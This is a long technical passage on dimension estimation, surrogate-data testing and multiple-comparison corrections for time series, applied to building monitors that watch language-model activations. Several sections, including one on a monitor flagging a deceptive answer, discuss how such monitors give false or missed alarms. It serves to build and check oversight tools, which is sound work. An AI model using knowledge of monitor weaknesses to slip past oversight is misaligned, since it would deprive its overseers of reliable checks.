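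Grassberger suggests choosing W by plotting the number of close pairs against their separation in time. In a good record, the number at separation k is proportional to N − k, with no excess at small k. A space-time separation plot gives more detail by showing, for each separation in tokens, the distance within which a fixed fraction of pairs lies. *Space Time plot*, a manual page for the statistical language R, recommends setting W where these curves level off. Setting W at the first zero of the autocorrelation may make it too short, because autocorrelation measures only linear dependence. If the curves never level off, as with a reading that drifts through the whole answer, the record is too short to estimate dimension.

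### Reading a correlation integral

The analyst plots log C(r) against log r, with one curve for each value of D. The slope of a curve estimates the dimension, but only over part of the range. At the smallest distances there are few pairs, so the slope fluctuates. Below the noise level the slope rises towards D, because noise spreads in every direction. At distances near the size of the attractor, almost all pairs are closer than r, so the curve flattens. The estimate is usable only if the curve has a straight stretch between the noise level and the size of the attractor.

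That slope should then stop rising as D increases. For D = 1, 2, 3 and 4, an attractor of dimension 2.1 gives slopes of 1, 2, 2.1 and 2.1, whereas independent random numbers give 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the slope keeps rising with D. To measure the dimension, it is enough for D to exceed it, but the embedding theorem requires D to be more than twice the dimension.

Too little data can produce the same levelling off. Theiler considers points spread evenly through a D-dimensional cube with sides of length 1. The correlation integral is (2r − r²)^D, so the slope is close to D only when r is small. With 1,000 points in ten dimensions, r must reach 0.24 to include 100 pairs, and at that distance the slope is 8.6 instead of 10. The gap between the slope and D widens as D grows, so the slopes level off even though the points fill the whole cube.

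For fractals produced by symbols, the slope measured at a single distance can also be well off. The correlation integral of the middle-thirds set, which the two-symbol system traces, oscillates regularly around a straight line, so Theiler advises fitting the slope over several oscillations.

The error bar from an ordinary straight-line fit is also misleading, because each value of C(r) includes all the pairs counted at smaller distances. Takens proposed an estimator that uses every distance below a cutoff r₀:

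dimension = −1 / (average of ln(|v(i) − v(j)| / r₀))

The statistical error of the dimension estimate is the estimate divided by the square root of the number of pairs closer together than r₀, provided there are no more than N such pairs. With 400 such pairs and an estimated dimension of 5, the error is 0.25. This does not include errors from noise, drift or edge effects.

### How large a dimension the data can support

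Eckmann and Ruelle (1992), in *Fundamental limitations for estimating dimensions and Lyapunov exponents in dynamical systems*, set a limit that follows from counting pairs. N points form about N²/2 pairs. Suppose the straight stretch covers a factor of ten in distance and ends near the size of the attractor, where almost every pair counts. At the lower end, the share of pairs is 10^(−d) for an attractor of dimension d. At least one pair must remain there, so 10^d can be no larger than N²/2. Ignoring the factor of 2 gives

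d ≤ 2 log₁₀ N

The limit on the estimated dimension is 5.4 for 500 tokens, 6 for 1,000 and 8 for 10,000. An estimate near the limit is not evidence of low-dimensional dynamics, since a signal with hundreds of dimensions could give the same figure. Using a shorter straight stretch raises the limit, to 12.6 for 1,000 tokens if the stretch spans a factor of three in distance, but almost any smooth curve looks straight over so short a range.

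Estimating Lyapunov exponents takes more data because the analyst has to find a close neighbour for each point. There are only about N candidates for each one, which halves the limit on dimension, to 3 for 1,000 tokens.

Both limits are generous, since they accept a single close pair. Bradley and Kantz review stricter rules. One requires more than 42^d points even when the analyst can observe the full state. Another, for delay vectors, requires about

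N ≈ 10^d · e^(dhτ/2)

where h is the rate at which the dynamics produces new information. Even with h = 0, this is 10^d. Theiler thought that direct estimates from a time series would probably not be possible for systems with more than about eight active degrees of freedom, a number that roughly matches the attractor's dimension.

Permutation entropy needs enough windows to estimate how common each order is. It doesn't need close pairs, because it ignores distances. The navi-SAD rule of two windows per possible order requires 240 windows for D = 5, 1,440 for D = 6 and 10,080 for D = 7.

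| Tokens | Largest dimension, Eckmann and Ruelle | With 10^d points | With 42^d points | Largest D for permutation entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 1.7 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 6.0 | 3.0 | 1.8 | 5 |
| 2,000 | 6.6 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 6 |
| 10,000 | 8.0 | 4.0 | 2.5 | 6 |

The last column gives the window length, so a 5 there doesn't mean that permutation entropy can measure a five-dimensional attractor. Two windows per order is also a loose requirement, because short series give entropies that are too low on average. Independent random numbers have a true entropy of 1, but with D = 3 the estimates average about 0.97 over 30 windows and 0.997 over 300. A monitor that compares answers of different lengths will pick up this difference, so it should compute the entropy from the same number of windows each time.

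### When an embedding distorts distances

An embedding gives different states different delay vectors, but those vectors may be very close together. If two states are a distance of 1 apart and their delay vectors are only 0.01 apart, a reading error of 0.01 is enough to confuse them. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, values between 1 and 2 come in steps of 1/128, or about 0.008, so rounding alone could make the two states indistinguishable.

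Eftekhari, Yap and colleagues (2018), in *Stabilizing embedology*, study when this does not happen. They call an embedding stable if, for any two states x and x′ with delay vectors v and v′,

ε₁ ≤ |v − v′|² / (D · |x − x′|²) ≤ ε₂

for positive constants ε₁ and ε₂. The closer together these constants are, the better the reconstruction preserves distances. The theorem shows that most observables from a broad random family give a stable embedding if a quantity called the stable rank is large enough compared with the attractor's dimension. The required size also depends on the attractor's volume and on how sharply it bends.

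The stable rank measures how well such observables can tell states apart over D readings. It grows in proportion to D if the system is fairly predictable, so adding delays eventually gives a stable embedding. If the system is highly unpredictable, the stable rank soon levels off, and even very long delay vectors may not be enough.

The theorem covers autonomous systems, so for a language model it is mainly useful for choosing what to measure. An engineer with saved activations can compute the ratio for many pairs of windows that share the same recent tokens. If the ratio varies by a factor of 10,000, the same distance between delay vectors can correspond to state differences that vary by a factor of 100, and an alarm based on that distance would be unreliable.

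### Forecasting from an incomplete reconstruction

A reconstruction can fail these tests and still predict well. Garland and Bradley (2015), in *Prediction in Projection*, used Lorenz's method of analogues, which finds the past delay vector most like the present one and forecasts whatever followed it. They compared a full reconstruction, with D chosen by false nearest neighbours, against one with only two delays. They scaled the errors so that 1 is the average error from predicting that each reading will equal the one before.

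On a recording from a far-infrared laser, the full reconstruction scored 0.117 and two delays scored 0.148, or 0.119 with a better choice of τ. Two delays also did about as well as the full version, and often better, on a simulated atmosphere and on computer performance measurements. These forecasts were short-term, and Garland and Bradley expect accuracy to suffer at longer horizons because a two-entry vector discards information.

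The laser is an easy case because its dynamics are close to those of a one-variable map. Garland's thesis (2018), which extends this work, offers two explanations for the wider result. First, in a short, noisy series, two delays often hold at least as much information about the future as a full embedding. Second, the reconstruction often has the right overall shape with fewer delays than the theorems require.

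The settings that give the best geometry may therefore be wrong for forecasting. In *Leveraging information storage to select forecast-optimal parameters for delay-coordinate reconstructions*, Garland, James and Bradley (2016) chose τ and D to maximise the mutual information between the delay vector and a future reading. These settings gave more accurate forecasts than settings chosen by the traditional rules.

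A monitor's designer can likewise choose τ and D by how well the vectors predict labelled failures in answers held back from training. But the experiments predicted the next value of a physical or simulated signal, which is easier than predicting whether an answer is deceptive.

### A procedure for a 2,000-token transcript

1. Save the observable, the tokens and, if possible, the hidden states. Remove fixed templates and long verbatim repeats, without building vectors across the gaps, and subtract the average reading for each position, computed from other texts. If the first and second halves still differ clearly in mean or spread, do not estimate a dimension.
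2. Plot the autocorrelation and mutual information for delays of 1 to 50 tokens. Take the shortest delay at which the readings are nearly independent, say τ = 4.
3. Make a space-time separation plot and set W where the curves level off, say at 100 tokens. If they are still rising after several hundred tokens, do not estimate a dimension.
4. Run the false-nearest-neighbours test with the same minimum separation, comparing moments with the same next token where there are enough of them. Expect a rough answer.
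5. Plot the correlation integral for D = 1 to 8. At D = 8 there are 1,972 delay vectors and about 1.75 million pairs left after the exclusion. Accept a slope only if it is constant over a factor of ten in distance, rests on at least 100 pairs at the lower end, and stops rising as D grows. Requiring 100 pairs lowers the largest measurable dimension from 6.6 to about 4.2.
6. Repeat with W doubled, with two other delays and with a different observable. Discard the estimate if it changes by more than its error bar.
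7. If no slope passes, report no dimension. The delay vectors may still be useful for prediction, so start with D = 2 and test them on other transcripts against a predictor that sees only the recent tokens.

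## Testing the reconstruction against surrogate data

A dimension estimate can satisfy all these conditions and still come from something simpler than an attractor, such as random noise in which successive values resemble each other. The standard check is to compare the real series with surrogate data, which are artificial series that share chosen properties of the real one and are otherwise random. If the surrogates give the same dimension as the real series, the shared properties are enough to explain the estimate. The usual surrogates test a hypothesis that nobody would believe about a language model, so a monitor also needs comparisons that take the tokens into account.

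### The method

Theiler, Eubank and colleagues (1992), in *Testing for nonlinearity in time series*, set out the method. They noted that an error bar on an estimated dimension requires a model of the process behind the data, which is exactly what the analyst lacks. They put the error bar on the surrogates instead, because the analyst knows how those arose. The test has four steps:

1. State a null hypothesis, a simple explanation of the series that the analyst wants to rule out.
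2. Generate surrogate series that satisfy it, each as long as the real one.
3. Compute the same statistic, with the same settings, on the real series and on every surrogate.
4. Reject the null hypothesis if the real value is extreme compared with the surrogate values.

The statistic can be a correlation dimension, a forecasting error or almost any other number. Theiler and colleagues measured how many standard deviations the real value was from the surrogate mean, and mentioned that ranks would be more robust but need more surrogates. Schreiber and Schmitz, in *Surrogate time series*, recommend ranks because many of these statistics don't follow a normal distribution.

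Suppose the statistic is a forecasting error, and the analyst expects the real series to be more predictable than the surrogates. If the null hypothesis is true, the real series is another draw from the process that generated the surrogates. With 19 surrogates, each of the 20 series is equally likely to have the smallest error, so the real one has it 5% of the time. A one-sided test with a false-rejection rate of α therefore needs 1/α − 1 surrogates. A two-sided test rejects the null hypothesis if the real series has either the smallest or the largest error, so it needs 2/α − 1 surrogates. At a 5% rate that is 39, because the real series then has a 2 in 40 chance of having one or the other.

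Surrogates can also expose a faulty estimator. Theiler and colleagues estimated Lyapunov exponents for surrogates from linear processes. Nearby states converge in these processes, so the true exponents were negative, but the estimates were often positive. The team concluded that their fairly standard estimator was seriously flawed for noisy data and left it out of the study.

### Four kinds of surrogate

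**Shuffled surrogates** contain the real values in random order, so they test whether the order of the readings matters at all. Almost any series of activations will differ from its shuffled surrogates, because neighbouring readings are usually correlated.

**Phase-randomised surrogates** keep those correlations. The analyst writes the series as a sum of waves using the Fourier transform:

S(k) = Σ s(t) · e^(−2πikt/N)

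The size of S(k) gives the strength of wave k, and its phase gives the position of the peaks. The analyst adds a random angle α(k) to each phase, with α(−k) = −α(k) so that the result is real, and transforms back:

s*(t) = (1/N) · Σ S(k) · e^(iα(k)) · e^(2πikt/N)

The strengths of the waves determine the autocorrelation, so the surrogate keeps it, along with the mean and variance, but loses any other structure in the order of the readings. The null hypothesis is that the data come from a stationary linear Gaussian process, in which each value is a weighted sum of earlier values plus noise that follows a bell curve.

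**Amplitude-adjusted surrogates** allow for an instrument that distorts the signal. Adding many waves with random phases tends to produce normally distributed values, but a real observable may be skewed or bounded. The null hypothesis is therefore that the data come from a linear Gaussian process measured through a fixed distortion that preserves the order of the values, such as an exponential.

For example, if the data are 3, 10, 1, 4, we first draw four Gaussian numbers, say −1.2, −0.3, 0.4 and 1.5. We arrange them in the same rank order as the data, which gives −0.3, 1.5, −1.2, 0.4. Randomising the phases of this series might give 1.10, −0.06, 0.80, −1.44. We then rearrange the original data into the same rank order as these new values, which gives the surrogate 10, 3, 4, 1.

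**Iteratively adjusted surrogates** correct a bias in this procedure. The two rearrangements slightly weaken the correlations, and a sensitive statistic can detect the difference. Schreiber and Schmitz (1996), in *Improved surrogate data for nonlinearity tests*, measured this bias on 2,048-point series that satisfied the null hypothesis. A test that should have rejected 5% of them rejected 66%. Their algorithm starts from a shuffle of the data and alternates two steps. The first gives each wave the strength it has in the data and keeps its phase. The second replaces the values with the data's own, keeping their rank order. About seven rounds brought the false rejections down to 5%.

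| Surrogate | Keeps | Destroys |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled | Every value | All order in time |
| Phase-randomised | Mean, variance and autocorrelation | The distribution of values, and all other order in time |
| Amplitude-adjusted | Every value, and roughly the autocorrelation | All other order in time |
| Iteratively adjusted | Every value, and very nearly the autocorrelation | All other order in time |

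*Dynamics, Complexity and Time Series Analysis* (2026) calls the three basic methods Algorithms 0, 1 and 2, labels that often appear in software.

An analyst could instead generate surrogates by fitting a linear model to the data and running it. The fitted parameters differ from the true ones, however, and Schreiber and Schmitz explain that this makes the data an unusually likely outcome of the fitted model, so the test rejects the null hypothesis too rarely. Surrogates that directly reproduce the chosen properties of the data avoid this problem. *Constrained surrogates for arbitrary families of continuous probability distributions* (2026) lists exact tests for any statistic and any sample length among their advantages.

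### Faults in the surrogates

The Fourier transform treats the series as a loop in which the last reading is followed by the first. If the two differ, the loop contains a jump, and randomising the phases spreads that jump over the whole surrogate as extra roughness. In Schreiber and Schmitz's example, the first and last of 1,500 readings differed enough to make the surrogate visibly rougher than the data. They cut the series to a stretch of 1,350 readings with matching ends, and the roughness disappeared. A probe score that rises over the course of an answer has the same problem, because its first and last readings differ.

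Nearly periodic signals cause a different problem. Randomising the phases makes neighbouring frequencies interfere, so the surrogate's amplitude rises and falls even though the data's did not. Theiler, Linsay and Rubin (1992) examined the test's limits for such signals in *Detecting Nonlinearity in Data with Long Coherence Times*. Activations recorded on a table or a repetitive loop of text can be this regular.

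Some faults in surrogate data hide real structure. *Revisiting algorithms for generating surrogate time series* (2011) reports that the amplitude-adjusted and iterative methods can leave correlations between the phases. The surrogates then contain some nonlinearity themselves, so the test misses it in the data. The title of *Test your surrogate data before you test for nonlinearity* states a sensible precaution. Before computing any statistic, the analyst can plot the autocorrelation and the distribution of values for the data and a few surrogates, and discard the method if the surrogates visibly differ from the data.

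### What a rejection means

If the data fail the test with iteratively adjusted surrogates, the analyst may conclude that the series did not come from a stationary linear Gaussian process seen through a fixed, order-preserving distortion. The test does not show which part of that description is wrong. The process might be nonlinear, but it might also be non-stationary or have non-Gaussian noise, or the measurement might mix readings from different times.

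Nonlinearity is necessary for chaos, but it does not establish chaos or even determinism. Theiler and colleagues found one brain recording that differed from its surrogates by about eight standard deviations, although its estimated dimension kept rising as they added delays.

Harmless processing can also cause a rejection. Schreiber and Schmitz generated a series from a linear random process and replaced each value x with e^(x/2), which the null hypothesis allows. They then subtracted from each value the one five steps earlier. The differenced series rose slowly and fell fast, and the test rejected the null hypothesis at the 1% level. Navi-SAD also differences its readings, so a rejection there could come from the differencing. An analyst can avoid this by making surrogates of the raw series and differencing them afterwards, but the raw series has to be stationary, and navi-SAD's distances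 drift.

If the test doesn't reject the null hypothesis, the hypothesis may be true or the statistic may be too weak. Schreiber and Schmitz tested 1,560 monthly values of an index of Pacific air pressure against 99 surrogates and found no significant difference. Because the equations that govern the climate are nonlinear, they thought the most likely explanation was that a single monthly series captures too little of the dynamics to show that nonlinearity.

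### Rejections caused by change over time

Surrogates are stationary by construction, but the data may not be, which Bradley and Kantz call the "nonstationarity trap". *The power of surrogate data testing with respect to non-stationarity* (Timmer, 1998) shows that a small change over time can be enough to make the test reject its null hypothesis. Timmer simulated a linear oscillator driven by noise, with a period of about 10 steps, and let its amplitude rise and fall by 30% over each 250 steps. The change was hard to see in a plot and did not alter the spectrum. With 8,192 readings and 50 surrogates, a test using a dimension-like statistic still rejected the null hypothesis at the 5% level. Varying the period by 15% had the same effect, though neither system was nonlinear in the sense an analyst would have been looking for.

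For a language model, 250 tokens is a paragraph or two of text. A passage of code, a list or a shift in topic can easily change an observable's spread by 30%.

Several methods try to make surrogates that preserve how the signal changes over time. *Surrogate data for non-stationary signals* generates surrogates separately for short segments, which works for slow changes but not for jumps or spikes. *Band-phase-randomized Surrogates to assess nonlinearity in non-stationary time series* (2011) describes an earlier method for series with trends, the small-shuffle surrogate, which moves readings only short distances in time. *A new surrogate data method for nonstationary time series* (2010) randomises only the higher frequencies, so that slow trends survive. For a temperature record from 1880 to 2010, it randomised the top 98% of the frequency range.

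Text often changes abruptly, and even one jump can change the test's result. Schreiber and Schmitz added a single large kick to a 2,000-point linear series. The surrogates contained many small spikes instead of the large one, and the test rejected the null hypothesis at the 1% level. In many transformers, the hidden state at the first token is far larger than at later ones, so an analyst should drop the first token's hidden state before testing.

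### Why the linear null is too easy to reject

Removing drift and spikes would not solve the main problem, which is that tokens are discrete. For example, the two-symbol system with equally likely symbols is linear and stationary, and its latest value determines all the earlier ones. Its correlation dimension therefore stays at 0.63 however many delays the analyst uses. Iteratively adjusted surrogates contain the same values, but each further delay adds new randomness, so their dimension is about 1.3 for two delays and 1.9 for three.

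A test based on dimension would reject the null hypothesis only because the input takes two values, whereas the null hypothesis requires normally distributed input. The analyst might then report a fractal attractor. An observable driven by 50,000 possible tokens violates the same condition.

Schreiber and Schmitz argue that a test is most informative when the null hypothesis is plausible enough to believe without evidence against it. Nobody believes that activations are linear Gaussian noise, so an engineer learns very little from rejecting that hypothesis. The test is still worth running as a quick screen. If the chosen statistic doesn't distinguish the readings from their surrogates, a monitor based on it probably adds nothing to the readings' distribution and autocorrelation, which are simpler to compute.

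### Harder comparisons for token-driven activations

More demanding null hypotheses keep the model, the text or both, and remove only the property that the analyst wants to credit.

| Comparison | What stays the same | Claim it tests | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled text through the same model | Weights and token frequencies | The result depends on token order | Published |
| n-gram text through the same model | Weights and short-range token order | The result depends on longer-range order | Published |
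| Same text through random weights | Text and architecture | Training produced the result | Published |
| Same text with a shortened context | Text and weights | The result depends on distant tokens | Published |
| Matched text on other topics | Weights, length and format | The result reflects the behaviour and not the subject | Proposal |
| Fading-memory function of the tokens | Text and the response to recent tokens | The readings contain more than a fading trace of the text | Proposal |

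The published comparisons measured whole vectors, such as hidden states, rather than delay vectors built from a single observable, so someone building a monitor would have to repeat them with the monitor's own statistic.

To make a shuffled-text surrogate, the analyst permutes the tokens of a text, runs the result through the model and records the observable again. Shuffling the tokens changes the readings as well as their order, because the activations at each position depend on all the earlier tokens. A difference in dimension between the original and the surrogate might therefore come from a change in the distribution of the readings, so the analyst should compare the distributions too. *Semantic burstiness across principal directions of textual variation* (2026) uses fixed word vectors, so shuffling the words only reorders the path and preserves the distribution of every projection exactly.

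Du and Tanaka-Ishii (2025), in *Correlation Dimension of Auto-Regressive Large Language Models*, treated the log-probabilities of all possible next tokens as one vector per position and measured the correlation dimension of the resulting path. The dimension was about 6.5 for ordinary text and usually more than 10 for shuffled text. Text from n-gram models, which choose each token according to what usually follows the previous n − 1 tokens, had a lower dimension than ordinary text when n was small.

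Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) found a difference in the opposite direction in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*. They fed five models thousands of separate 20-token sequences and estimated the dimension of the cloud formed by the last token's hidden states at each layer. The dimension peaked in the middle layers for ordinary text but stayed low throughout for shuffled text. This is compatible with the earlier result, which describes a path through a single long text rather than a collection of short ones. Because shuffling can move a statistic in either direction, an analyst using a new one should plan a two-sided test unless a pilot on other texts establishes the direction.

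*The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models* (2025) averages over 20 random permutations of each 1,024-token prompt, which would be just enough for a one-sided rank test at the 5% level. The result can also depend on how dimension is estimated. In *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime* (2024), a linear measure of dimension grew with model width for both coherent and shuffled text, while a nonlinear measure hardly changed.

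Text with its words shuffled is an easy null to reject because it has no grammar. Shuffling whole sentences would keep the grammar and remove only the order of the argument. *A Zipf-preserving, long-range correlated surrogate for written language and other symbolic sequences* (2026) describes artificial text that keeps word frequencies and long-range correlations, so running it through the monitored model would be a stricter comparison than a plain shuffle. N-gram text is a stricter null when n is larger, but if n is large and the source text is short, the generator mostly copies the source.

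**Random weights.** Cheng and colleagues found no peak in dimension in untrained models, and in copies of Pythia saved during training, the peak grew as training went on. The peak is therefore a product of training, but low dimension by itself is not. *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024) studies models in which training adjusts only the embeddings and output layer. On language modelling, these models' hidden states were concentrated in fewer directions than those of fully trained models, with ten directions accounting for more than 30% of the variance.

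The statistic will differ between random copies, so the test needs more than one. Nineteen copies with different random weights allow a one-sided rank test. Standard starting weights are much smaller than trained ones in some layers, so a second set of copies could instead shuffle the entries within each trained weight matrix.

Suppose a monitor reports an unusually low dimension for a deceptive answer about insurance. The analyst can collect 19 honest answers of the same length and format, each on a different topic, and rank all 20 by dimension. If the deceptive answer does not rank lowest, ordinary differences between topics could explain its low dimension. If it ranks lowest, the analyst still needs to compare it with honest answers about insurance, since those may also have unusually low dimensions.

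The dimension can differ widely between topics. Du and Tanaka-Ishii used Qwen2.5-32B to measure it for 60 long articles from one philosophy encyclopedia. The values ranged from 3.3, for the article on the prisoner's dilemma, to 8.3, and 54 of the 60 lay between 5.2 and 7.7. An alarm that responded to a drop from 6.5 to 5.5 would go off for several ordinary articles.

**A fading-memory function.** The last comparison tests whether the readings contain more than a trace of recent tokens. The analyst fits

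ŝ(t) = a + Σ ρ^k · g(w(t − k)), for k = 0 to K

where g assigns a number to each token and ρ, between 0 and 1, sets how fast its effect fades. Giving each of 50,000 tokens its own free number would require too much data, so g can be a weighted sum of a few components of the token embedding. The analyst should fit the function on other texts, apply it to the text under test, and make iteratively adjusted surrogates of the leftover part, s(t) − ŝ(t). Adding each of these back to ŝ(t) gives a surrogate that responds to the tokens in the same way as the real series.

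This null hypothesis gives the correct result for the two-symbol system. With ρ = 1/3 and g equal to the system's input b, the function reproduces every reading once the effect of the starting state has faded. This leaves no residual, so the surrogates match the data and the test doesn't reject the null hypothesis.

A rejection shows only that this particular function is inadequate. The text determines every reading in a transformer, so a flexible enough function with a long enough memory would always fit. The part the function doesn't explain may also vary more after some tokens than others, which would violate the assumption behind its surrogates.

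An engineer with an open model can test memory more directly by limiting the model to a fixed number of recent tokens at each position. Du and Tanaka-Ishii did this with three models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. The dimension rose from about 3 with the shortest contexts to about 8 at 32 tokens, then fell to about 6.5 with long ones. By this measure, the models' response to a text depends on more than the last 32 tokens. Part of the difference may come from position, because with a shortened context every reading is taken near the start of the text the model sees.

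### Controls with known dynamics

A negative result is informative only if the test would have detected an effect that was present. The analyst can check this by running a positive control, a system with known dynamics, through the same software with the same settings.

Theiler and colleagues showed that the result of a surrogate test can depend heavily on the settings. They simulated the Mackey-Glass equation, a model of blood-cell production that is chaotic for the values they used and has a dimension of about 3, and took 4,096 readings in each of two runs. In the first, they sampled far too often, set the delay to a single sample and included pairs of points that were close only in time. The estimated dimension levelled off at a low value, which looked like success, but the surrogates' estimates levelled off too, and the difference never exceeded three standard deviations. In the second,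 they sampled 30 times less often and excluded pairs fewer than 100 samples apart. The estimate again levelled off, but it was far from the surrogates' estimates.

Controls can also show how complex a system the pipeline can handle. Theiler and colleagues summed one to four independent Hénon series and, from 8,192 readings, estimated dimensions of 1.2, 2.3, 3.5 and 4.8. Each added series weakened the evidence against the null hypothesis, while more data strengthened it. In another simulation, they detected nonlinearity with only 512 readings, even when the noise was as strong as the signal.

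For a language model monitor, the control series should be as long as a typical answer, with the same number format and about the same level of noise. If the pipeline fails to find the structure in a Hénon series of 500 readings, its failure to find structure in a 500-token answer is little evidence that none exists. A soft-token loop with a known cycle would be a more realistic control, because its readings come from a language model.

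An autonomous control does not show whether the pipeline can cope with tokens. The analyst can build a matched pair of driven systems and feed both of them the tokens of a real answer:

x(t + 1) = x(t)/3 + b(w(t + 1))

x(t + 1) = 3x(t) + b(w(t + 1)), keeping only the part after the decimal point

Here b assigns a fixed number between 0 and 1 to each token. The first system is the two-symbol system with more symbols, and its Lyapunov exponent is still −1.10. In the second, small differences triple at each step, so the exponent is +1.10. Both systems receive the same input, and their exponents don't depend on it. If a pipeline reports a positive exponent for both, it is picking up the variety of the tokens, and a positive exponent from real activations would not be evidence of chaos. Linear random series are a useful third control, because a test at the 5% level should reject the null hypothesis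 for about 5% of them.

### Testing many heads at once

A 5% test applied to each of a model's 1,024 attention heads will reject the null hypothesis for about 51 of them on average (0.05 × 1,024), even if it holds for every head. If the heads are independent, this number has a standard deviation of about 7. If they are correlated, it can vary far more, as it did when Project Navi shuffled the labels used for its count of 338 heads.

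The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so that the chance of even one false rejection stays below 5%. Each head must then pass at 0.05/1,024, or about 0.005%. A one-sided rank test at that level needs

1,024/0.05 − 1 = 20,479 surrogates

Across all the heads, that is about 21 million series. A two-sided test needs 40,959 surrogates per head. With 19 surrogates per head, the smallest possible p-value is 5%, so no head could pass the corrected test, however unusual it was.

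Testing all the heads together takes less computation. The analyst makes each surrogate for the whole set of heads at once, which preserves the relationships between them. Schreiber and Schmitz do this for several channels by adding the same random angles to the phases of every channel. Text-level comparisons do it automatically, because running the model once on a shuffled text produces a new series for every head. The analyst then standardizes each head's statistic, using its mean and standard deviation over all the datasets, real and surrogate, and represents each dataset by its largest standardized value across the heads.

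If the real dataset's maximum across heads is larger than those of all 19 surrogates, at least one head is unusual at the 5% level. Using 99 surrogates makes this a 1% test. The test needs no correction for the number of heads, because each surrogate's maximum is also taken over 1,024 heads.

Identifying the responsible heads requires new data. The analyst can pick candidate heads using one set of texts, then test only those heads on another set. For 51 candidates, a one-sided test with Bonferroni correction needs 1,019 surrogates per head, about a twentieth of the original number.

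Trying three delays and four values of D on every head raises the number of tests to 12,288, which gives about 614 false positives at the 5% level. Theiler and colleagues warn about the same effect when an analyst tries several statistics, and recommend keeping count and raising the threshold. *Temporal Memory in Repeating Fast Radio Bursts* (2026), an astrophysics paper, corrects for the different numbers of symbols it uses to encode its data, and runs three families of surrogates, each to answer a different question. Choosing the statistic after looking at the data is harder to correct for, because nobody can count the options the analyst would have considered. Schreiber and Schmitz advise choosing it on separate data, and a monitor's designer usually has plenty of other transcripts for this.

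## Earlier reports of low-dimensional chaos that did not hold up

During the 1980s, researchers estimated correlation dimensions for ice ages, brain waves and the flickering of an X-ray star, and several of them reported attractors with only a few dimensions. Provenzale, Smith and colleagues (1992) point out in *Distinguishing between low-dimensional dynamics and randomness in measured time series* that the method had revealed low-dimensional chaos in several well-controlled laboratory experiments, where the experimenters could adjust the system's settings. For natural systems, researchers made conflicting claims about attractors in the same data, and most of the claims did not survive re-analysis. Epileptic seizure prediction is the closest precedent for a safety monitor, because its developers used these measures to trigger an alarm and could check the alarm against real seizures.

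### An attractor for the ice ages

The mixture of oxygen isotopes in shells from deep-sea sediment depends on the climate in which the shells formed, so a core from the sea floor provides a time series of past ice ages. Nicolis and Nicolis (1984) set out to show that such a series is enough to determine key properties of the climate system. They estimated an attractor dimension of about 3 from a record of about the past million years. If they were right, a model with a few variables might reproduce the ice ages.

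Two years later Grassberger, who had helped devise the method they used, reported in *Do climatic attractors exist?* (1986) that there was "no sign of such an attractor". He examined a record of the worldwide climate over the past one to two million years, averaged over 5,000-year periods, and a record of yearly averages for a local climate over the past 7,000 years. According to Theiler's *Some comments on the correlation dimension of 1/f^α noise* (1991), Grassberger used a simplified form of surrogate testing.

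The first record has only 200 to 400 readings, while the rule of 10^d points requires about 1,000 to estimate a dimension of 3. Even Eckmann and Ruelle's more generous rule limits estimates from 200 readings to dimensions below 4.6, so an estimate near 3 from such a short record is weak evidence of an attractor. The second record was long enough to reveal a three-dimensional attractor, but it covers one place after the last ice age, so the absence of an attractor in it is weak evidence about the ice ages. Grassberger undermined the evidence for a climate attractor but did not prove that none exists. He has since called dimension estimation "an inherently ill-posed problem", because it extrapolates to distances so small that any finite record has too few pairs of points that close together.

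Sediment cores also have a timing problem. A core gives readings at known depths, and the analyst has to assign an age to each depth and interpolate to get evenly spaced values. Interpolated values lie on a smooth curve between the real ones, so they lengthen the series without adding information. Ice ages also have an outside driver, slow changes in the Earth's orbit, so even a sound dimension estimate from a long record might have included the driver's dimension as well as the climate's.

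### Noise with a finite dimension

Some systems without an attractor give a low dimension however long the record is. Osborne and Provenzale showed this in 1989 with random noise. They built each series by adding waves with random phases, and made the power at frequency f proportional to 1/f^a. With a = 0, all frequencies are equally strong and successive readings are unrelated. As a grows, the slow waves dominate and the series wanders. For a between 1 and 3, they found

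correlation dimension = 2/(a − 1)

Noise with a = 1.5 therefore gives 2/0.5 = 4, and noise with a = 2, the spectrum of a random walk, gives 2. No small set of variables generates either series.

Theiler derived the formula from how fast the noise wanders. Over k steps, the typical distance that it moves is proportional to

k^((a − 1)/2)

The distance a random walk travels in k steps grows as the square root of k, so the walk takes four times as long to go twice as far. The points within a distance r of any point on the path include those the walk visited just before and just after it. Doubling r takes in four times as many of these points, as on a surface of dimension 2. With a = 1.5, the distance grows only as the fourth root of k, so doubling r takes in 16 times as many points and the dimension comes out as 4.

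A random walk in three or more dimensions, unlike a path on an attractor, may never return to where it started, so almost all of its close pairs of points are neighbours in time. The slope then stops rising as more coordinates are added, just as it would for an attractor. Osborne and Provenzale used a separate noise series for each coordinate, but delay vectors built from one series behave similarly. The value at which the slope levels off describes how crinkled the path is and is unrelated to the number of variables that produced it.

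More data does not help with pure power-law noise, because its slowest waves are always about as long as the record. In real noise, slower waves usually stop getting stronger beyond some limit, so a long enough record gives the right answer. Provenzale and colleagues simulated a noise of this kind with a = 2. A series of 4,000 readings, about 15 times as long as its correlation time, gave an estimated dimension of 2.5, and the estimate rose slowly as the series got longer. A nonlinear random process with a similar spectrum also gave 2.5, so evidence of nonlinearity would not have shown that an attractor existed.

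For noise with a = 2 and a correlation time of T steps, Theiler's formula requires many more than T^(D/2) readings before the noise looks random at every distance. With T = 100 tokens and D = 6, that means much more than a million tokens. An exclusion window avoids the problem with far fewer readings. On pure power-law noise, the window removes every pair, so the output is, in Theiler's words, "a plea for more data" instead of a false dimension.

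Sudden jumps can make noise look low-dimensional, just as slow wandering can. Provenzale and colleagues took uncorrelated noise between −1 and 1, added alternating upward and downward jumps of about 10, on average one every 100 readings, and obtained an estimated dimension of 2.7. Researchers had earlier found a pattern in the correlation integral of the X-ray star Hercules X-1, and had attributed the large fluctuations to low-dimensional chaos and the small ones to something more complicated. The simulation produced a similar pattern from chance alone, so the pattern is not a reason to infer chaos in Hercules X-1, although chaos remains possible.

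### Brain recordings

An electroencephalogram (EEG) records voltages from electrodes on the scalp or inside the skull. In 1986 Agnessa Babloyantz and Alain Destexhe reported low-dimensional chaos in the EEG from one case of epilepsy, and other groups reported low dimensions in EEGs from healthy people. These findings were attractive because they suggested that billions of neurons might together behave like a system with only a few variables.

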